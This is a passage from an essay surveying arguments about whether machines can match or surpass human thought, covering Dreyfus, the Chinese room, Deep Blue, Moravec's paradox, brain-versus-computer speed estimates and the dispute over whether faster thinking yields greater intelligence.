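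The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the case for know-how at length in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later books. He argued that a learner driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, but an experienced driver just responds to the road rather than applying the same rules faster. If a programmer asks the experienced driver for her rules, she remembers what she was taught rather than reporting what she now does, so a computer programmed with her answers drives like a learner.

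Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day. Most researchers then were trying to write knowledge down as explicit rules, and their systems tended to fail when something unexpected happened. But a neural network, which adjusts millions of numerical connections as it works through examples, can pick up a skill that nobody has put into words. The computer still executes exact instructions, but these are instructions for arithmetic, and none of them is a rule such as "brake for cyclists". They are laws of behaviour in Turing's sense. Dreyfus thought neural networks more promising than explicit rules, but doubted that they would generalise as people do without something like human bodies and needs. That is a much weaker claim than saying computers can't have know-how.

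He also warned against what he called the first step fallacy. In Mark Bishop's retelling in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, a monkey that climbs a tree gets a little nearer the moon but will never reach it by climbing trees. This is a fair warning to anyone who extrapolates from one impressive program. But we know the monkey will fail because we know how far away the moon is and that trees stop growing, and nobody has a comparable measurement of how far machine learning can go.

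### The Chinese room

Searle's Chinese room is the best-known argument that computers lack something people have. Searle argued that the man following the rules handles the symbols only by their shape, and that no amount of this is enough for him to know what they mean. The most common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, like a single nerve cell in a brain, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand a word. His critics say his head would then contain two minds, and the two sides have repeated these arguments for decades.

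Turing had met an earlier version of the objection from the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who wouldn't accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing imagined an examiner asking the machine why its first line compared somebody to a summer's day and not a winter's day, and getting sensible answers. If such answers aren't enough to show that the machine thinks, he argued, nobody has grounds for believing that other people think. Searle would not have been satisfied, but he disputes the machine's understanding, not its performance.

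Bishop tries to support Searle with experiments in which researchers made image-recognition networks misclassify a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. This is good evidence that the networks of 2014 recognised things differently from people, and a good reason not to let one control a weapon. But the misclassification is a failure of performance, and Searle would still say that the network understood nothing even if engineers fixed it completely.

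### Deep Blue against Kasparov

Chess was one of Dreyfus's favourite examples. He held that a master sees at once which part of the board matters and calculates only there, whereas a computer has to search through possibilities. In the 1960s he harshly criticised the programs' play, and in 1967 one of them, MacHack, beat him. A more important test came in May 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in a six-game match in New York. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before.

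Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second, while Kasparov examined a handful. At three minutes a move, Deep Blue could examine about 36 billion positions before it played, and Kasparov could examine 540 if he managed three a second.

The speed advantage is smaller than it sounds. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking one half-move further ahead (one move by one player) means examining about 35 times as many positions, and 36 billion positions are too few to cover seven half-moves. A shortcut lets a program skip lines that can't affect its choice. At best, this roughly doubles how far ahead it can look. Even with the shortcut, a machine a thousand times faster would see only about four half-moves further. Kasparov's judgement about which 540 positions to examine was therefore worth almost as much as a speed advantage of 67 million to one.

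Deep Blue did replace selective judgement with speed, but it needed an enormous amount of speed as well as human help. Grandmasters helped IBM's engineers choose openings and tune the formula the machine used to score positions. Without a decent formula, Deep Blue would have examined more positions and still made bad decisions.

The match lasted only six games, and Kasparov played the last one far below his best, so it left some doubt about whether the machine was the stronger player. He wanted a rematch, but IBM retired the machine. Later results removed that doubt. Aggarwal and colleagues date the last win by a grandmaster against a top program to 2005.

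The same method did not work for other games, such as Go, where a player often has some 250 moves to choose from and it is very hard to write a formula for working out who is ahead. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in 2016, it relied on neural networks that had learned from games which moves were worth considering. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero used the same approach in chess, and beat a conventional program while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions a second. Machines therefore first beat the best human players with very little of what Dreyfus admired in a chess master, and later acquired a good deal of it.

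*Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, from the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even if some part of human thought is very hard to reproduce, machines could do the same work in another way, as Deep Blue did. On this view, all that matters is whether they become able to predict and steer the world. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that a machine can't beat us because it doesn't think as we do. But chess is an unusually easy test for machines, because both players can see everything, the rules never change, and a program can practise against itself any number of times. In war, a general can't see everything the enemy is doing, and nobody can fight the same war a million times to find out which strategy works best.

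### Moravec's paradox

Deep Blue couldn't move its own pieces, so one of its engineers sat opposite Kasparov, read each move off a screen and made it by hand.

In 1950 Turing wondered whether to begin with an abstract activity, such as chess, or to give a machine good sense organs and teach it English as one teaches a child. He didn't know which was better and recommended trying both. Moravec reported in *Mind Children* (1988) that the abstract tasks had turned out easier. It was fairly easy, he observed, to make computers reach adult standards on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

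His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly died, so our brains now do both superbly without our noticing. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because we are bad at it, so a machine doesn't have to be very good at it to overtake us. Picking a mug out of a full sink feels effortless, but a robot has to work out where one wet, shiny object ends and the next begins, then grip the mug without breaking it.

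If Moravec was right, Lucas and Penrose should have looked for the human advantage in everyday physical tasks, such as clearing a table, rather than in logic, where machines were already strong. But Moravec's paradox isn't a reason to expect a lasting human lead either. It concerns what engineers found hard with the methods and computers they had, and recognising objects in photographs, once a standard example, has become routine. Moravec himself took the paradox as a measure of how much computing power a robot would need, not as a permanent barrier.

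### Bishop's concession

In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that once people developed artificial intelligence it would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at Reading, had predicted much the same in *March of the Machines* (1997). He wrote that robots already had the brain power of an insect, that robots with the brain power of a cat would soon follow, and that machines as intelligent as humans would come next and usurp us.

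Bishop had worked with Warwick at Reading and disagreed with both men. He held that computers will never replicate all human faculties, because they lack understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight. He relies on Searle for the claim about understanding and on Penrose for the one about insight, but the argument about consciousness is his own. If running a program were enough to make a robot conscious, he reasons, a cup of tea would be conscious too, because one can match the changing states of any object, step by step, to the states the program goes through. Critics reply that the tea, unlike the robot, wouldn't have responded correctly to a different input. Of the three claims, only the one about insight directly implies that machines will fail at some task.

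Bishop infers from these claims that there is a permanent "humanity gap", so that a person working with an AI system will always be more powerful than the system alone. That doesn't follow, because a machine may lack a human faculty that is of no use for the task. In chess, for example, teams of people and computers could beat computers playing alone for some years after 1997, but the programs became so strong that a human partner now has little to add and may spoil a good move.

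Bishop nevertheless thought Hawking was right about the danger. In the short essay *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, he argues that machines which fall well short of people may still threaten humanity's future, above all as autonomous weapons. His example is two booksellers on Amazon who, in April 2011, let software set their prices for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. One program kept its price a fraction below its rival's, and the other kept its own about 27% above. Each round therefore raised both prices by roughly a quarter, and at that rate a $100 book passes $20 million in 52 rounds. The price reached $23,698,655.93. Bishop fears that armed robots facing each other across a border, such as the one between the two Koreas, could escalate in the same way, ending in the use of nuclear weapons.

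People who argue that machines will never match human thought usually want to conclude that humanity is safe. Bishop accepts the premise but rejects the conclusion. Any bookseller would have seen that the price was absurd, so human judgement was superior, but neither bookseller was looking. They failed the first step of Wiener's condition, which is to notice the problem. The race in premise 3 also gives armies a reason to leave the slow human out.

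The objection still has some force. If Bishop is right about the humanity gap, nothing will succeed us as Hawking feared, and Good's chain of ever-better designers may never start. But people could still destroy themselves with machines that nobody would call intelligent. That wouldn't quite be obsolescence, since the machines would depend on us, and a border war alone wouldn't kill everyone. Bishop also doubts that a robot could set out to subjugate mankind, because it can't form its own goals and someone would have to program it to do so. But the two pricing programs listed a biology book for $23 million without having that as a goal.

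## How fast brains and computers work: estimates from 1988 to 2026

Moravec and Vinge both predicted when thinking machines would arrive by comparing computers with the brain, so their forecasts depend on how accurate that comparison is. Brains don't come with a specification that lists their speed, as chips do, so researchers have compared brains and computers by how fast the parts switch, how many operations the whole carries out, how much information passes between the parts, how much a person gets done in a second, and how much energy each uses. Computers are far ahead on some of these measures and behind on others.

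### Signal speed

The best-known figures come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He puts the peak rate of a nerve cell at about 200 signals a second and the rate of a modern processor at about 2 billion cycles a second, which makes the processor's parts ten million times faster. Signals travel along a nerve fibre at 120 metres a second at most, while light inside a computer travels at 300 million metres a second. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage.

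Bostrom points out that slow signals limit the size of a brain. If any two parts have to exchange a signal and a reply within ten milliseconds, a brain can be no more than about 60 centimetres across. A computer that met the same condition could be as big as a dwarf planet.

The brain's parts all work at once, so a computer whose parts are ten million times faster does not think ten million times faster. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, estimates in *Brain performance in TEPS* that the brain has 180 to 320 trillion synapses, each passing on between 0.1 and 2 signals a second on average. The total is 18 to 640 trillion signals a second. A processor that ran at 2 billion cycles a second and handled one signal per cycle would need between 9,000 seconds (two and a half hours) and 320,000 seconds (nearly four days) to process one second of brain activity.

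That example is unfair to real chips, which also do many things at once. But a clock cycle is a poor measure of useful work. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Nvidia's A100 AI chip needs about 30 cycles to read from its nearest store of data and 200 to 350 to read from the next one. At a billion cycles a second and 350 cycles a read, the chip can make about 2.9 million reads a second, one after another. That is roughly 14,000 times a nerve cell's peak rate, which is a large advantage but far less than ten million times.

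*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, arrives at a similar number. The estimate assumes that it takes a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one nerve signal. A transistor that switches a billion times a second could then do the work of a million signals a second. The fastest nerve cells send about a hundred, so the machine could think 10,000 times faster. The site offers this as an illustration of what is physically possible. If the work of one signal took ten million operations instead of a thousand, the machine would have no speed advantage.

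Bostrom himself draws the safer conclusion that the brain is bad at calculations in which each step depends on the result of the one before, because it has time for so few steps in a row. For this reason a computer will beat a person at long division, but the same may not be true of other kinds of thinking.

People seldom notice these limits because they usually compare themselves with other animals. Korteling and colleagues (2021), in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, suggest judging human intelligence on a scale from zero to what is physically possible. Human beings look very clever beside chimpanzees, but on that scale nobody has shown that they are anywhere near the top. (Whether moving up it in speed alone would make a mind more intelligent is a separate dispute.)

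### Operations per second

To compare whole systems, Moravec looked for a part of the brain whose job engineers could already reproduce. He chose the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and movement at a million points about ten times a second. The calculation in Moravec (1998) has four steps:

1. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection.
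2. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 instructions a second. This is a billion, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.
4. So matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Step 3 is the doubtful one. In *Mind Children*, Moravec started from the same retina but scaled it up by the number of nerve cells, and he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he got 10 trillion (10¹³) operations a second. Scaling by brain size instead multiplied the answer by ten. Both versions also assume that the rest of the brain's tissue computes as efficiently as the retina's, and nobody knows whether it does.

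In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* Moravec argued that computer chess supported his estimate of the brain's power. His *ROBOT* (1998) estimated that Deep Blue's special chips processed chess moves as fast as a computer of 3 million MIPS would. A machine with 3% of the brain's supposed power had matched the world champion, Kasparov, which is plausible if people can use only a small part of their brains for chess. But this is weak support, since Deep Blue needed so much power partly because it searched blindly where Kasparov used judgement.

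Other writers based their estimates on the number of connections in the brain. Foresight Institute's *hepp human equivalent processing power* multiplies up to 100 billion nerve cells by up to 10,000 connections each and up to 100 signals a second, for a total of 10¹⁷. This total is a maximum because every factor is, and few cells signal that often for long. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), estimated about 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing by the early 2020s, and a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029.

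Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is the most careful attempt to estimate the brain's computing power. One of his methods starts from the number of signals that cross synapses, which he puts at 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ a second. If reproducing the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 arithmetic operations, matching the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. After comparing this with other methods, he concludes that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He thinks it less than 10% likely that the task needs more than 10²¹. He allows for such high figures because synapses and the cells around them may do important work that a count of signals leaves out.

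The fastest supercomputer in the public rankings is LineShine, in Shenzhen. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), from the organisation that ranks these machines twice a year, credits it with 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on a standard arithmetic test. TOP500 left the top ten unchanged in November 2026. Dividing that speed by each estimate gives the number of brains it is worth:

| Estimate of the brain | Operations a second | Brains that LineShine equals |
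|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | 220,000 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 22,000 |
| Carlsmith, enough more likely than not | 10¹⁵ | 2,200 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | 220 |
| Foresight Institute | 10¹⁷ | 22 |
| Carlsmith, less than 10% likely to fall short | 10²¹ | 1/455 |

The brain remains ahead only in the bottom row. The comparison is rough, because an "operation" means something different in nearly every row. LineShine's test uses numbers with about sixteen significant digits, and a synapse is far less precise than that. AI chips save time and power by using coarser numbers. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on such numbers, so on Carlsmith's middle estimate a single chip has had the raw power of a brain for some years.

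Moravec predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach his earlier figure of 10 trillion operations a second by about 2020 or 2030, and graphics cards costing under $1,000 had already done so by 2017. Kurzweil was too optimistic. In 2023 a card costing about $1,000 did about 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly a hundredth of what he expected. Machines did not begin to think like people when they reached Moravec's target, and language models arrived only after years of work on methods and training. Computing power may be necessary for a thinking machine, but these dates are little help in predicting when one will arrive.

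### Communication between parts

Besides doing arithmetic, a computer has to move numbers to where the arithmetic happens, which is often slower than the arithmetic itself. On a second test that TOP500 reports, which requires fetching much more data, LineShine performs 22 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, 1% of its speed on the first.

AI Impacts thought that communication might be the bottleneck for brains as well, and in 2015 it proposed comparing brains and computers in traversed edges per second, or TEPS. The TEPS benchmark measures how many links, or edges, a computer can follow each second as it searches outwards from a starting point in a huge random network. A brain can't run this test, so AI Impacts counted each signal that crosses a synapse, a link between two nerve cells, as a traversed edge. This gives the brain the same 18 to 640 trillion a second. The best computer of November 2014,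 Sequoia in California, managed 23 trillion, so the brain was between about 0.8 and 28 times as fast.

The counts aren't quite alike. Each point in the benchmark has about 32 links, while a nerve cell has several thousand. A computer can also load any network, while a brain has only its own. AI Impacts expected such differences to matter little but admitted it had not looked into all of them.

Computers have since passed most of the estimated range for the brain. One edition of the Graph500 list, which ranks computers on this benchmark, puts Japan's Fugaku first at 139 trillion TEPS, six times Sequoia's score. In late 2025 Nvidia reported 410 trillion TEPS on a cluster of 8,192 H100 chips. This is 23 times the low estimate for the brain and about two-thirds of the high one. The brain may still be ahead, but only if its synapses are about as numerous and active as AI Impacts thought possible.

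### Simulating a brain

A 2013 result favoured the brain more strongly. Japanese and German researchers used the K computer, then one of the fastest in the world, to simulate a network of 1.73 billion nerve cells, about 1% of the size of a human brain's. The computer took about 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity, so it ran about 2,400 times slower than real time.

Later simulations have narrowed the gap. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a model with 86 billion cells, as many as a human brain has, running on 14,012 graphics chips. It had 47.8 trillion synapses, well short of AI Impacts' estimate for a real brain. In 2025 Japanese and American researchers used Fugaku to simulate a mouse's cortex, with about ten million cells, in much finer detail. Each simulated second took about half a minute. Neither model ran in real time. Much smaller networks can run faster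 than that, as a team at Jülich, in Germany, showed in 2022 with a model of about 77,000 cells.

The brain keeps its lead on this measure, but it is odd to judge a machine by how fast it can imitate a different kind of machine part by part. The reverse test would have a person imitate a computer with pencil and paper. Moravec puts human performance at general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, which is less than one instruction a second. At that rate, a person would need more than thirty years to imitate one second of a processor that carries out a billion instructions a second. Neither this result nor the K computer's 40 minutes is good evidence of whether people or computers think better.

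### Ten bits per second

The measures so far compare hardware. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) instead measured how many bits per second of a person's behaviour matter to the task at hand. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among 1,024 equally likely options carries ten bits.

Their first example is a typist copying a manuscript. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five letters a word this is ten keystrokes a second. Each keystroke carries much less information than the number of keys suggests, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. On average a letter carries about one bit:

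2 words × 5 letters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second.

How hard the typist strikes each key doesn't count, since it makes no difference to the text.

Perhaps slow fingers are to blame. To test this, Zheng and Meister turned to competitors who study a Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and then solve it. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so knowing which one is in front of you takes 65 bits. (Their preprint misprints the exponent as 16, but 65 bits is right.) In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, Tommy Cherry spent about 5.5 seconds looking:

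65 bits ÷ 5.5 seconds ≈ 11.8 bits per second.

Cherry hardly had to move his fingers in those seconds, but his rate was still about the same as the typist's. Among memory champions, the record holder for memorising ones and zeros took in 4.9 bits a second, and one who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in nearly 18.

The senses take in far more than a person acts on. Each of the six million colour-detecting cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, or 1.6 billion for the whole eye. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion and divide it by the ten bits a second that a person acts on, which gives a ratio of about 100 million. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister says that psychologists usually explain the gap by competition for some limited resource in the brain, but never identify the resource.

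Part of that gap comes from the way they count. Their figure for the typist leaves out letters that a reader could have guessed, but their figure for the eye multiplies one cell's capacity by six million, even when thousands of neighbouring cells are receiving light from the same patch of blue sky. The ratio is also smaller at the optic nerve, whose million fibres carry at most about 100 million bits a second by Zheng and Meister's own estimate. That is still ten million times the typist's rate, and correcting the count won't eliminate the gap.

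### What the figure leaves out

Ten bits a second is a round figure, and Zheng and Meister's own table gives 39 for speech across 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading English. They say the speech figure doesn't account for much of the redundancy in language, and that both figures are of the same order of magnitude as ten. The reading figure may also be too high. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an average reading speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction, which is about 20 bits a second at five letters a word and one bit a letter. There is a reasonable case for using 40 instead of 10, but the difference is small compared with a gap of a hundred million.

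The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski raise a more serious objection in a published comment. In Xie and Alanwar's summary, the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which uses most of the nerve cells in the central nervous system. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

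It is hard to say how much higher the rate is. Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has an interest in the answer, estimates about 465 bits a second by counting 14 groups of joints, each taking one of ten positions ten times a second. But this treats every posture as equally likely, which overestimates the rate, just as assuming that the typist hits keys at random would overestimate hers. Someone whose left foot is in the air, for example, will almost certainly put it down next. Still, some small adjustments in posture do matter to the task. A waiter carrying a full tray across a wet floor makes dozens of corrections that he couldn't report afterwards, and he will drop what he is carrying if he makes them badly.

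Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, says the figure is low because it counts choices. A skilled Rubik's cube solver makes only a few choices a second, such as which face to turn. Each choice leads to many finger movements, corrections by touch and checks by eye, but these don't add to the total unless they change the choice. Jiang also notes that measurements of outward behaviour can't rule out faster planning inside the head.

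Throughput leaves out the computation behind each choice, which is its most important omission for the question of who thinks faster. A chess position with 35 legal moves offers a little over five bits of choice at most. If Kasparov took three minutes over a move, his throughput was about 0.03 bits a second. Deep Blue's was the same if it took three minutes, although it examined vastly more positions. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit at most, whether the question is "Is it raining?" or a problem that has occupied mathematicians for a century. Throughput therefore doesn't measure the difficulty or quality of the thinking.

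It does show how little of the brain's parallel machinery is available for deliberate thought. Zheng and Meister stress that although the senses process thousands of things at once, people pursue one train of thought at a time, and even a chess grandmaster considers possible moves one after another. Parallel processing helps the brain compare well with computer hardware, but an accountant still can't check ten sets of books at once. A firm with enough computers can do that by running ten copies of a program.

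Zheng and Meister draw a conclusion close to the obsolescence argument. They suggest that once the last human driver retires, engineers could rebuild roads and junctions, which now suit people working at ten bits a second, for machines that work at thousands. People would then be wise to stay away, "just as snails should avoid the highways". They also claim that machines will excel at every human task simply because computing power doubles every two years, but that doesn't follow, as the fate of Moravec's and Kurzweil's predicted dates shows. The point about roads is better because it doesn't require machines to be cleverer than people, only that somebody finds it profitable to set a pace that people can't keep up with.

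### Energy

The brain's clearest remaining advantage is energy efficiency. It runs on about 20 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that LineShine uses 42.22 megawatts, enough for about two million brains. El Capitan, the American machine in second place, does 1.809 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on 29.69 megawatts, or about 61 billion operations per joule. If the brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does 50 trillion per joule, about 800 times as many. That ratio falls to about 8 at the bottom of Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ and rises to about 80,000 at the top.

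The result is similar for communication. The most efficient machine in Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025) list for small networks follows about 22 billion links a second for each watt. AI Impacts' estimate for the brain is 0.9 to 32 trillion, or 40 to 1,400 times as many, on a far larger network. Even so, Xie and Alanwar report that sending signals between nerve cells in the human cortex takes 35 times as much energy as computing with them.

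Dividing the brain's power by its rate of output greatly understates its efficiency. At 20 watts and 10 bits a second, the typist uses 2 joules for each bit of output. *Brain activity and cognition* cites measurements in blowflies that put the energy needed for a bit of visual information at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, 40 trillion times less. But nearly all the typist's energy goes to processing that keystrokes don't measure, including seeing the manuscript and keeping her upright.

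The brain's energy efficiency would not protect a clerk's job. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain, but at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour this costs about 10 cents an hour. No employer will keep a clerk on to save that much, especially since she also needs a wage and energy for the rest of her body. Efficiency matters much more in a machine that has to carry its own power. A soldier can think all day on a few sandwiches, but a robot with a one-kilowatt-hour battery could run an H100 for less than an hour and a half, even if it never moved.

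## Whether faster thinking makes a greater intelligence: the dispute since 1993

Premise 2 is that machines will exceed people in both speed and quality of thought. Many writers have treated the two as one, assuming that a mind that thinks fast enough will also think better. Others have disputed this since 1993, usually by arguing that a dog's mind would not gain human insight by running faster.

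### Vinge's dog

Vinge used the example of a dog while discussing his story of a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his guards. He called this kind of mind weakly superhuman, because a person with enough time could do whatever it does. To contrast it with a mind that is better in kind, he asked whether a thousand years of dog life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, the thousand years would last less than nine hours, and most owners would expect the dog to still think like a dog afterward.

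Vinge still thought speed could be dangerous, since his prisoner escapes. But he guessed that a merely fast mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which is plausible, since it would have lived through tens of thousands of years by then. People who repeat his example of the dog usually leave out his qualification that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before running it at high speed.

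### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separated Good's intelligence explosion from what he called a speed explosion. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had set out the argument for a speed explosion in 1985. It goes like this:

1. Computing speed doubles every two years.
2. Once machines as capable as human engineers design the chips, each doubling takes two years of the machines' own time.
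3. After the first doubling, the machines do two years' work in one. So the second doubling takes a year, the third takes six months, and so on.
4. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, speed becomes infinite within four years.

Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite speed, but he thinks machines could still become far faster than people. The argument also depends on factories making each new chip as quickly as the machines design it.

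No machine in this scenario has to be more intelligent than the first. Chalmers does not count an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence, and he points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, though they would work well together. If each generation were twice as fast as the last and also 10% more intelligent, the tenth would arrive just before the end of the fourth year, 1,024 times as fast as the original and 2.6 times as intelligent. The 10% gain rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, and faster chips are not evidence for this thesis.

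Brain emulation shows the difference between faster thinking and greater intelligence. An emulation is a computer simulation of a brain, accurate enough to behave much as the brain's owner would. Better hardware would make it faster, but a more accurate copy of an average brain would still have only average intelligence. Chalmers compares this to ordinary reproduction, where better sex doesn't produce cleverer babies. He nevertheless thought that emulated brains, run fast or in large numbers, might discover through research how to build a better mind.

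Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguished speeding up a whole simulated world from speeding up only the thinker. If the whole world runs twice as fast, its inhabitants notice no change, except that people outside seem slower, though no less intelligent. If only the thinker speeds up, she has more time to consider each thing she observes, so her decisions should improve. But the wait for anything new to consider also feels longer to her. For a doctor who thought a thousand times faster than her colleagues, a blood test that takes a day would seem to take nearly three years. Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can work out from so little information.

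Hutter also points out that the value of extra computing power depends on the program. Many learning programs stop improving, but some programs keep finding better answers for as long as they run. The extreme case is AIXI, his mathematical definition of an ideal decision-maker, which would choose as well as possible in any situation if it had infinite computing power. A machine with the right program would therefore need only enough speed. Hutter concludes that it is hard to draw a clear line between speed and intelligence, although he is sure that people are more intelligent than dogs, not faster.

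Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the distinction between speed and quality superintelligence standard. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer. Bostrom thought either could eventually build the other, so the difference matters most for what a machine could do soon after it starts running.

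### Walsh's argument and Yampolskiy's reply

Walsh (2016), an AI researcher in Sydney, turned Vinge's aside into the "fast thinking dog" argument in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, saying that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess. He was answering people who believe that machines will become superintelligent because silicon is faster than brain tissue and gets faster every couple of years. Walsh argued that human intelligence also depends on many years of experience and training, and he saw no reason to think that a higher clock speed could replace them.

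Walsh expected machines to surpass people within thirty or forty years, and denied only that their intelligence would then grow exponentially. He thought people might have to painfully program much of the improvement themselves.

Walsh's point about computational complexity shows more exactly what speed can't do. Suppose a delivery firm's computer finds the shortest route by checking every possible order of stops, and can just manage 20 stops overnight. With 22 stops there are 462 times as many orders, and with 23 more than 10,000 times as many. A computer a thousand times faster could therefore handle only two more stops. In practice, as Walsh acknowledges, firms use shortcuts that find a good route without checking every order. But planning a round of 200 stops takes a better method, not just a faster machine.

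Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that most intelligence tests have a time limit, so greater speed would raise the score. This is true, but only up to the score the candidate would get with unlimited time. If she answers 40 of 60 questions in the time allowed and could answer 50 with no limit, infinite speed would get her to 50, and Walsh is interested in the ten she still couldn't answer.

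Yampolskiy's bolder reply is that nobody has tried training a dog for thousands of years. Trainers have taught animals some sign language and simple arithmetic, and he argues that a dog with that much training might learn to play decent chess, because its brain is a neural network much like ours. To the objection that dogs lack the necessary brain structures, he answers that some people who are missing most of their brain tissue have nearly normal abilities. But the tissue they have left is human, so these cases are weak evidence that a dog's brain could support similar abilities.

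He also compares the dog to Intel's 286 processor of the 1980s, which was too slow to recognise live speech but could have done it at a higher speed. Extra speed helps the processor only because somebody can write a speech-recognition program for it to run, and the dog has no chess program to speed up. Yampolskiy is right that only an experiment on a simulated dog could settle the matter, but the analogy supports Vinge's version of the point, in which somebody has to rewire the dog first.

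### Kelly: no single scale

All these writers assume that minds can be ranked, at least roughly. The American technology writer Kevin Kelly denies this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017). He holds that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities and that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly expects future machines simply to think differently from people.

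Kelly is probably right that there is no single scale of intelligence, but some comparisons don't need one. A machine that equalled people at every mental task and beat them at some would be ahead however anyone weighted the tasks. Kelly doubts that any one machine will do this, because engineers always have to trade one strength against another. He observes that after two centuries of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. But machines still replaced the people who cut wheat by hand. Farmers didn't need a combine harvester to do everything a person could, and they could buy other machines for other jobs.

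Chalmers had already restated his argument so that it needs no general measure of intelligence. It requires one ability, such as programming, that helps to produce more of itself, and another that people care about and that grows with the first. Whether the two grow together has to be settled case by case. Chalmers thinks the capacity to do science is more likely to grow this way than the capacity to be happy.

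Kelly also asks why human beings shouldn't already be at the upper limit of intelligence. Bostrom's book suggests that people are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, because they started one as soon as they were able to. This isn't proof, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the first species clever enough to build a computer had also reached that limit.

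Kelly's objection does not exclude a fast mind either. His list of the kinds of mind that might be superior to ours in some way begins with the one he calls easiest to imagine, a mind like a human one that answers faster.

### A fast mind that already reasons like a person

The dog argument works against anyone who thinks that speed alone produces intelligence, since a dog still couldn't play chess if it thought faster. But under premise 1, engineers have built a machine that can do whatever a person can, and a sped-up person is very different from a sped-up dog. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) make a similar point in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, where they say that the possibility of brain emulation undermines the argument.

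An emulation of a competent chemist that ran a thousand times faster than she does would get through nearly three years of thinking in a day. It would have no ability that she lacks, but within a week it could read everything in her field, learn the statistics she never had time for and follow up the ideas she dropped because a grant was running out. Work like this may account for much of the difference between a competent chemist and an excellent one. The rest is ability that more time wouldn't supply, just as more listening wouldn't teach a tone-deaf man to tune a piano by ear.

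Dogs have lived with people for well over ten thousand years, and each puppy still starts about where its ancestors did. In the last thousand years, people went from the abacus to the computer with brains no faster than before. Human thought builds on itself, so a machine that thinks as people do could gain a great deal from extra time. But this rough comparison overstates what a lone emulation could achieve, because billions of people lived during those thousand years and could try things out and correct one another. A single mind might keep defending an early mistake the whole time.

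### What longer reasoning achieves

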